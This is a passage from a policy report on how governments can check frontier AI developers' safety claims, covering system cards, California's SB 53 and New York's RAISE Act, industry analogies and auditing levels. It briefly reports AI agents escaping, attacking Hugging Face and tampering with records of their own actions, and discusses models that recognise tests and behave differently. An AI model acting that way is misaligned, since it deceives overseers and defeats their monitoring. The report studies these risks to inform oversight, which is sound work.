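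Regional bodies could go further by employing testers on behalf of all their members. At UK AISI's average cost per employee, a team of 20 would cost about $9 million a year, or about $160,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members if they split it equally. For about a decade, countries in the East African Community have jointly assessed some new medicines, and each national regulator then makes its own decision. AI testing could work the same way, with countries sharing an evaluation and each deciding whether to buy or restrict the system. The EU already pools this work in the AI Office.

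State and regional governments can also build capacity. New York State set out a testing plan in November 2026. Its law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, puts oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which already employs bank examiners and lawyers. Their experience should help with inspecting documents, but it will help much less with weapons-related tests, which need classified knowledge that the federal government holds.

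For many poorer countries, the AI systems their own governments already use are more pressing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, less than 0.5% of it on oversight and governance.

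These audits need no frontier expertise and can be very informative. Eticas, Galdon Clavell's organisation, examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in one Latin American country for the risk that their rights will be violated. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the model flags the 5 percent of children with the highest risk scores, and it missed about one in four of those whom the authorities later separated from their families. About three children in 1,000 are separated, so out of 100,000 children the model would flag 5,000 and find about 220 of the 300 who were separated.

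Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce mainly because nobody requires or pays for them, and that people would develop the skills if there were paid work. They want development banks and charities to require independent audits as a condition of funding. As auditors, they would benefit from this, but their record does show that audits happen when a funder pays. A German development programme paid for thirteen shorter assessments in Africa and Asia, which found fixable problems in every system.

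The same record suggests that in some countries institutions limit evaluation more than money does. A funder paid for the child-welfare audit and auditors delivered it in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it, and Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on it. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, a court ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system. The law allowed officials to use the system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but the examiners found that they had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it. The system was ruled unconstitutional.

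## What a company's own safety report can prove

A government with too few testers can instead read what developers have already published about their models. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages and contain dozens of test results. Anyone can check some of its claims, but checking others requires the company's own records.

*Validating Claims About AI*, from the Stanford University institute HAI, advises policymakers to ask what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. The answers depend on the kind of claim.

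### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The model without its filters, the tasks and the scoring rules | Weak testing makes the model look less able |
| How well the safeguards work | The product, the test requests and the marking rules | Attackers find a request that nobody tested |
| Which procedures the company followed | Dated records and interviews with staff | The company rewrote the procedure first |
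| That no serious incident occurred | Logs, and reports from possible victims | Nobody noticed the incident |

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a claim about the model's ability that depends mainly on staff opinion. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its staff whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. Repeating the survey would only show what Anthropic's staff believe. An outsider could check the model's ability by giving it and some junior researchers the same work, but would need realistic tasks and a lot of computing power.

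OpenAI's safeguard claim for GPT-6 Astra is that the model refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in the company's own test set. An outsider can send the public product other hacking requests, but will probably get a different percentage. Without OpenAI's requests and marking rules, the outsider can't tell whether a ten-point gap means that the company exaggerated or that the outsider's requests were harder.

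Evidence of what a model can do does not show how well its safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models, all now obsolete, questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look similarly risky.

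The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded nine companies. In response to a questionnaire, OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An inspector could confirm this claim about procedure by comparing the dates of the outside tests with logs of staff use. OpenAI deserves some credit for the answer, since no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

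Another weakness of claims about procedure is that the company writes the procedure. It can loosen its safety framework and then truthfully report that it followed the framework. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers.

The claim that no serious incident occurred is the hardest to check because it requires showing that something didn't happen. OpenAI, for example, told California's investigators about far more escapes by its agents than it had disclosed to the public. The groups behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund lawsuit allege that AI agents also tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. An outsider can ask the library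 or the police what happened, but if an agent quietly copied some files, the victim may not know.

### The argument for relying on company reports

The case for letting a company's report replace a government evaluation has four premises:

1. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else.
2. It tests the model properly.
3. It reports what it finds.
4. If it did not, someone would catch and punish it.

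If all four are true, a government can spend its money on something else. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true of a particular report, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent.

The fourth premise also supports the third, because the threat of punishment gives a developer a reason to publish bad news. It supports the second only if the law punishes careless testing as well as lying.

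### What the developer knows

The first premise is true of training data, internal use and unpublished test results. It is less reliable for incidents, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

Outsiders sometimes know more about a model's abilities too. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety work, gives an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, its review of reports from 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored only 0.24 in the company's own tests, so changing the tester made a much bigger difference than changing the model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

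### Whether the developer tests properly

That gap probably comes from elicitation, and AI Lab Watch describes two larger gaps. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both methods are valid, but allowing several attempts is closer to real use when a person can easily pick the best result.

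AI Lab Watch says it chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common weak elicitation is. Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous turned out to be right, but its tests had not justified that conclusion, and the same method could have cleared a dangerous model.

The site also criticizes companies for not explaining how they get from results to conclusions. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests related to biological weapons. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, without saying which result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Either company's conclusion may have been correct, but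 a reader could not tell from the reports.

The leading companies had improved their testing by 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now document how they elicit their models' capabilities, including tests on versions that do not refuse harmful requests. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. A claim that one of those models cannot help an amateur make a weapon therefore depends on indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to questions.

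Rivals can find things that a developer's own tests miss. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of those questions and made more mistakes.

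These results include findings about both companies' models that neither had an obvious reason to advertise. But the exercise mostly examined how the models behaved, and much less whether they could do something catastrophic. Each company had also developed its tests on its own models, which may have made those models look better. A rival has a commercial reason to find faults, but also a reason to be gentle if it wants the other company to take part again. A government could remove the reason to be gentle by making such tests compulsory.

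### Whether the developer reports what it finds

Developers seem to report results on ordinary benchmarks accurately. The research group Epoch AI checked this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the published one. Mistral's published score came from another tester that the company had endorsed.

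| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The test could miss a modest exaggeration, because a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about four to six points to count as significant. But the published scores average only 0.7 points higher, so large and widespread exaggeration is unlikely.

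This is good evidence that companies rarely lie about a number that others can check, but much weaker evidence about tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers can get GPQA's questions and the models are on sale, so a false score would soon embarrass the company. A developer also wants a high score on GPQA, so it has strong reason to elicit the model's full ability. On a test of whether the model can help make a weapon, a low score lets the developer release the model with fewer safeguards, and the developer could get that score without lying by putting little effort into eliciting the ability.

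Most claims in company reports are also harder to check than a GPQA score. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used six criteria to judge whether a reader could validate each claim with only the information released alongside it. Only 21 percent of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to what the company had used to run it.

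The 79 percent of claims that nobody can verify may still be true. Chaudhury calls his study a proof of concept, and different criteria would give a different percentage. A company could easily fix two of the three main problems by writing more precisely and describing its tests in full, without giving anyone access to the model.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule found a similar weakness in a larger sample. He graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, and judged 38.1 percent of them well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated. Developers did not write the HELM reports, and many model cards on Hugging Face describe small models, so the percentages may not apply to frontier developers.

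Companies may also leave a subject out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises from 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it discloses nothing about its security. Saying little is partly justified here, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. A public report therefore can't contain all the details, but a government inspector could see them in confidence.

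The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty in grading companies. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers assessed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and the rest came from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade |
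|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

(Elsewhere the index gives OpenAI a C+, with the same score.)

The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also has trouble telling whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. The grades reflect more than openness, since Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for its preparations for extreme risks. Still, a company that described excellent tests but never ran them could get a good grade.

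There are other reasons to be cautious about the index. Several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which also quotes Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-weight models. Mistral is partly right, because anyone can test an open-weight model's abilities without trusting the company's report, but that doesn't help verify claims about training, procedures or incidents.

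The index is most useful to a government as a list of what is missing. It finds that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Among the companies that do use outside testers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, and others disclose little about whether testers may publish their findings.

### Whether anyone would catch and punish a false report

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of the fourth premise so far. OpenAI was caught because the victim noticed the break-in. A misleading test result has no victim, so to discover it, someone would have to repeat the test, read the company's files or hear from an employee.

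Punishment has been slower, and by early December neither the European Commission nor California had penalised OpenAI. Johnson reports that California accuses OpenAI in its lawsuit of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is true, a developer can delay punishment by controlling the evidence, at least until a court steps in.

At least three American states now have laws relevant to this problem. The Future of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

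According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

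California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The RAISE Act is similar because New York amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The main differences are in enforcement:

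| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to write further rules | Narrow | Broad |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Charge on large developers | None | A share of the office's costs |

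These laws make the third and fourth premises more credible. Companies used to be able to break the promises in their safety frameworks without legal consequences, but can now be penalized for it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if there is a lawsuit. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

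Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that others can now compare their disclosures under the two laws with what they tell investors and customers. A company that tells California about a serious risk but doesn't tell its shareholders could be sued over the difference. For a large developer, such a lawsuit may be a bigger threat than a $1 million penalty, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

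### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave unchecked

Neither law sets a standard for the tests. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that runs a weak test, believes the result and reports it accurately has probably complied. The good-faith exemption also protects the developer, unless a court decides that relying on such a test was unreasonable.

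An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public reports. New York reduced its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

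The laws also do not give officials access to a model or money to test one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably cannot check whether legally required disclosures about training data are misleading, because they lack expertise in AI. California's emergency office is unlikely to be better equipped to check a claim about biological weapons.

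The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

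The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet the first three definitions, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. It might meet the fourth, because some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, but OpenAI could argue that these small trials did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A law meant to ensure that officials learn about loss of control may therefore not have required anyone to report the best-known case. The heading of California's lawsuit over the attack cites only older, general laws, not SB 53.

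The ban on false statements could also make reports less informative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption and the required summaries limit this effect, but a vague summary is still safer for the company than a precise one. It would help to require each summary to include details such as the number of attempts, the elicitation used and the result that would have changed the conclusion.

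New York may be able to write such a rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act, a broader power than California's emergency office has. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail", which SB 53 does not. But both laws could face federal challenges, because President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

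### How much a reassuring report should change a government's mind

Suppose that 10 percent of new frontier models are dangerous in some particular way, and that developers report 95 percent of the safe ones as safe. How much a reassuring report is worth then depends on how often developers also report dangerous models as safe. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous despite such a report:

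P(dangerous | reported safe) = (0.10 × m) / (0.10 × m + 0.90 × 0.95)

Here m is the share of dangerous models that developers report as safe. For 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, the results are:

| Share of dangerous models reported safe | Dangerous models reported safe | Safe models reported safe | Chance that a model reported safe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
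| 10% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

If a developer's testing or reporting is weak, its report that a model is safe lowers the chance of danger only from 10 to 6.6 percent, so a government that was worried before reading it should still be worried. The same report lowers the chance to 1.2 percent when the developer misses few dangerous models. The report may look identical in both cases, so the reader has to find out how the developer tests.

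A company's report that its model is dangerous is stronger evidence than a report that it is safe. Even in the 60 percent case, developers would report 40 dangerous models and 45 safe ones as dangerous, so such a report would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 47 percent. Officials can therefore act on a warning, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its Astra models, with less checking than they would need for a reassurance, although a company may sometimes exaggerate a model's power to advertise it.

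An independent evaluation can improve on a weak company report. If a government tested every model that developers had reported safe, and its test also passed 95 percent of safe models but only 10 percent of dangerous ones, about 812 safe models and 6 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passed would then have about a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous. This assumes that the government's mistakes are unrelated to the developers'. If officials used the same weak method and missed the same 60 dangerous models, the chance would stay at about 7 percent.

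The example also shows how much a law against false statements can achieve. Suppose that of the 60 dangerous models reported safe, developers honestly misjudged 45 and lied about 15. A law that stopped every lie would reduce the chance that a model reported safe is dangerous from 6.6 to 5 percent. Reducing it to 1.2 percent would also require tests good enough to catch 35 of the 45 misjudged models.

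## Self-certification and private auditors as substitutes for state evaluation

Companies in several other industries also test their own products, and regulators rely on the results. This works fairly well in medicine, but it has gone wrong in aviation, car making and banking, each time for a reason that matters for AI.

### Four industries that produce their own evidence

| | Who tested | Who could check | What happened | Main reason |
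|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | The FAA | Two crashes | Key officials did not know how powerful a new control system had become |
| Volkswagen diesels | Volkswagen | US regulators, in a laboratory | The cars polluted far more on the road | The cars could recognise the test |
| Loans under Basel II | Banks, with their own models | National supervisors | The models predicted too few defaults | A lower estimate saved the bank money |
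| New medicines | The manufacturer | The regulator, with patient data and site visits | The regulator sees failures that journals do not print | The regulator sets the terms and gets all the results |

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor. In two crashes that killed 346 people, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

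*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about "excessive self-certification and deference". The word "excessive" matters because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. But the Boeing employees authorised to do this work depended on the company for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. A 2020 law now requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and lets it fine managers who interfere with them.

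American regulators could have repeated Volkswagen's emissions test and still been fooled. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

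A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving two of the models around with portable instruments, and published its results in 2014. California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen offered a software fix. The regulator tested the fixed cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen explained the discrepancy only in September 2015, when it confessed after regulators had threatened to keep its next models off the market by refusing to approve them.

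AI models can also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to cheat, but a model might learn to behave differently when tested without anyone at the company intending it, so even an honest developer could submit misleading results. Researchers got around the problem with the cars by measuring them in ordinary use, but an AI developer holds most of the records of its model's ordinary use.

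The Basel II rules of 2004 gave large banks a financial reason to underestimate risk. The rules let them use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and a lower estimate meant that a bank needed less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank with €100 billion of loans at a risk weight of 100 percent needed capital of 8 percent, or €8 billion. If its model produced a risk weight of 40 percent, it needed only €3.2 billion.

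Many banks had used these rules for barely a year when the 2008 crisis came, so the crisis is an imperfect test. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) provides a better one, using loans by German banks. The banks' models, which supervisors had approved, predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans issued under the model-based rules had lower risk weights than loans under the standard rules, yet they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks knew about the extra risk.

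In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could no longer reduce its total risk-weighted loans below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gave a risk weight of 100 percent in the example, the bank would need at least €5.8 billion in capital, whatever its model showed. A similar floor would suit AI. A government could, for instance, require strong protection against theft of the weights for every frontier model, even if a developer's reassuring test results allowed it to relax some other safeguards.

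Drug companies have at least as much reason for optimism as banks, and they run most of the trials of their own medicines. But in the United States, they must submit a trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving anyone a new drug. The FDA can inspect the hospitals where a trial took place, and it gets individual patients' data, so its statisticians can redo the analysis. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that AI has no equivalent framework.

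Access to all the results makes a large difference. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files on 74 trials of the same drugs. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published as failures. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared successful, although the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

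Someone reading an AI system card is in the position of someone who learns about drug trials only through journals. The journals and the FDA both relied on trials run by the companies. The FDA got a much more accurate picture without repeating those trials, but to do so it needed a legal right to all the trial data and staff who could analyse it.

The FDA's system still misses some dangerous side effects. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Brundage and colleagues also note that the system grew out of disasters. The United States began requiring approval before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

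### How far AI resembles medicine

Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. UK AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, while drug trials usually take years.

Drug regulators know what to count, such as deaths or heart attacks, and car regulators have emissions limits in grams per mile. No regulator has set an accepted limit on how much an AI model may help an amateur make a weapon, and scientists still disagree about how to measure that help. An AI company and its auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same results, even if both act in good faith.

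Few people are available to settle such disagreements. In a letter opposing one of California's audit bills, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). These groups had an interest in saying so, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, largely agree. They report that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, standards are at an early stage, and companies usually set the terms in confidential contracts.

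Re-checking a company's result should be much cheaper in AI than in medicine, at least for tests that don't need human volunteers. An evaluator with access to a model can run the same test on an identical copy, or on a thousand copies at once, whereas nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same patients.

Governments could also borrow part of medicine's system before the science of AI testing is settled. A developer could file its planned tests with the state before starting them, then report every result, including those from tests it abandoned. The filing might take days of work, and it would make an unwelcome result much harder to leave out. It would not improve a weak test, which is why the FDA reviews trial plans.

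### An experiment with pollution auditors

A government without enough testers can require companies to hire auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required this of polluting factories, but the arrangement worked badly until researchers changed who hired and paid the auditors.

Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. The auditor measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system with 473 factories over two years. They left about half of the factories, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others they made several changes at once:

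- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched those repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it was not simply a result of using more honest auditors.

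The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its severest penalties for extreme violations, since the worst polluters had more reason to fear those penalties once auditors reported honestly.

This is unusually good evidence because the random split rules out most other explanations. It can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. AI is also harder to measure than smoke. Competent engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney, but one competent team may get a very different score from another on the same model because it elicited the model's abilities better. An AI auditor could therefore soften a report by trying less hard, and this would be harder to prove with a repeat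 test.

### Four levels of assurance

A private auditor is a non-state body that checks a developer's claims or practices, whoever pays it. The value of these checks varies widely, and loose terminology makes it harder to judge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) notes that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. A company can use the word "audit" for anything from three weeks of testing through its public interface to a year of letting outsiders read its internal files.

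In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such cases apart. The costs and dates they give are rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor assumes about the company | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Its statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
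| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the models' internals, test logs, full safety documents and staff interviews | It may be careless but is not actively deceiving anyone, and the parts examined are typical | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, records of computing use, and the right to examine anything | It may cut corners and hide things, but has not corrupted the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
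| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and software, and inspections at short notice | It may cheat with great skill and resources | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Both levels need technology that did not yet work at the necessary scale. For example, an auditor must account for a company's computing power to be confident that the company has not trained a model in secret. At AAL-4, the auditor would also check the chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" assurance and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement.

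They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's investigation at OpenAI is harder to classify because it used internal records and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but lasted only six days.

The scale's main benefit is that it requires auditors to state what they took on trust. The feasible levels give little protection against a dishonest company. AAL-2 can catch sloppy work, cherry-picked results, or a model that differs from the one on sale. It is not meant to catch sophisticated fraud, so a company that behaved as Volkswagen did might well pass. Governments can't yet buy an audit that would reliably detect deliberate deception.

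Even an accurate audit can mislead people about the company as a whole. A developer has many models and versions, and the auditor may examine only the best-behaved one. The developer may later give that model a new tool or loosen its filters. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. The public product may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company and not just a model.

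Brundage works at AVERI, a group that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that test models for developers. More auditing would bring them work and influence. Their table of what each level cannot detect makes them more credible, because people who only wanted to sell audits would have left it out.

### Arguments for and against private auditors

The practical argument for private auditors is that they can pay more than governments, hire faster and change their methods without new legislation. Auditors who work with several developers can also compare them and spread good practice. The cost to these companies is small, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

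Brundage and colleagues want mostly private audits under public supervision, partly so that no single institution has all the power over AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is a fair concern after a year in which CAISSI stopped publishing its reports. But the Federation wants a federal body to accredit the auditors, and a president could pressure that body as easily as a testing agency. Private auditors would still help, because several organisations are harder to silence than one office.

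The oldest objection is that auditors tend to please the clients who pay them. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Accounting has faced this problem for decades. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved the accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. The United States then created a public board to inspect auditors and limited the other services they may sell. But in 2020 the German payments company Wirecard turned out to be missing €1.9 billion, after its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

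AI auditors may depend on their clients even more than accounting firms do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. An auditor that earned equal fees from five of them would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and lost its business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to have varied sources of income, which will be hard to achieve with so few customers. At AAL-3, they would bar the audited company from paying the auditor.

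An audit can also be too narrow in scope. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as an example of one that seems too narrow to change what companies do.

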